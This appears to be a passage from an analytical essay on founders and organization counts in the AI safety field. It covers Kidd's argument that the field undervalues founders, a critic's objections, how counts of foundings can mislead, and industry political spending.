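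| Other businesses | Eric Gastfriend (ARI), Daniel Colson (AI Policy Institute), Joep Meindertsma (PauseAI) | Dan Balsam (Goodfire) |
| Safety organizations and their donors | Andrea Miotti (ControlAI), Nick Beckstead (Secure AI Project) | Four of Resolution's founders, from Timaeus |

AI companies have supplied founders to both policy and technical safety organizations. A researcher who joins a company may later move to a nonprofit, perhaps with a better idea of what outsiders need to test. This is another reason to doubt that competition from companies and government simply reduced the number of founders.

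People from ordinary businesses were more common in policy organizations than in technical safety organizations. Someone who has run a software company can organize protests or commission a poll without years of training in machine learning.

Kidd was a quantum physicist in Australia and discovered effective altruism during his doctorate, according to BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. He is now co-executive director of MATS, a training programme.

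### Whether the field undervalues founders

Kidd's main argument for more founders is about how fast the field is growing. He wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications to be a MATS mentor were growing by 50% a year, while the number of working researchers was growing by only 25%. At 25% a year, the field would be about six times larger in eight years. Kidd discusses making it 10 to 100 times larger, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year over the same period. Existing organizations are unlikely to hire that fast, so he wants more people to start new ones.

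Kidd thinks several things hold founders back. People who worry about catastrophe tend to be cautious, while founders have to take risks. Grantmakers have sometimes slowed young organizations' growth on purpose. Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals allowed for new organizations, but he thought they emphasized individual researchers much more.

One critic replied that the most prominent founders to come out of AI safety are arguably those of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose companies build the technology that people in the field worry about. The critic added that someone who only wants the field to grow could take a job at an existing organization. Kidd answered that he had groups like Redwood, METR and Horizon in mind.

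The critic mainly feared that inexperienced founders would drift into work that pays. They might set out to make AI safe and end up selling leading developers simulated tasks for training AI models. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety. The critic replied that this business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within two years.

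Kidd also credited Halcyon Futures, which helps founders get started, with a part in launching Goodfire, Transluce and AVERI. The critic was much more pessimistic about all three and proposed that a panel judge them in five years. Their disagreement is hard to settle by counting foundings, because it is about whether the organizations were successes.

Another commenter gave what may be the best argument for Kidd's side. An organization that hires someone could usually have found another candidate nearly as good, but if a founder doesn't start an organization, it may never exist. This applies mainly to work that nobody else is doing. A further commenter said that METR already tests models and Goodfire already studies how they work, so a founder who starts a fifth testing company adds much less than one who notices a neglected problem.

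Kidd is probably right that the field needs more people who can build organizations, but McAleese's tables don't suggest a shortage of people willing to start them. The tables list 14 technical groups founded in 2023 and 2024 that have five or fewer staff. Kidd worries that researchers finish their training faster than jobs appear, and a founder who stops at two employees creates few jobs for them.

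### Why a count of foundings can mislead

Those 14 small groups had about 41 people between them in 2025. Resolution alone plans to have 40 to 80 within two years, so a count of new organizations would understate its relative size. The guaranteed part of Resolution's grant, $108 million, would have kept CAIP open at full size for 67 years.

A founding can also add to the count without adding anyone to the field, as Resolution's did at first. And the count misses growth at older organizations, such as the many new jobs that Redwood Research's $36 million grant could pay for.

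Comparisons between fields have the same problem. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* compares the 3,907 nonprofits with observer status at the UN climate talks with about 45 organizations in AI safety governance, and describes the AI field as two orders of magnitude smaller. The climate list includes every group that registered to attend, including universities and business associations, whereas McAleese searched for groups that specialize in advanced AI. The climate movement is certainly far larger, but comparing these two numbers doesn't establish how much larger.

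Much of the industry's political money did not pass through an AI organization. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to campaigns in the 2026 elections, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $50 million, according to Miller and colleagues. Leading the Future had received $75 million of that combined total by mid-October. Most of the rest probably went to parties and candidates, and might influence how the recipients vote on AI.
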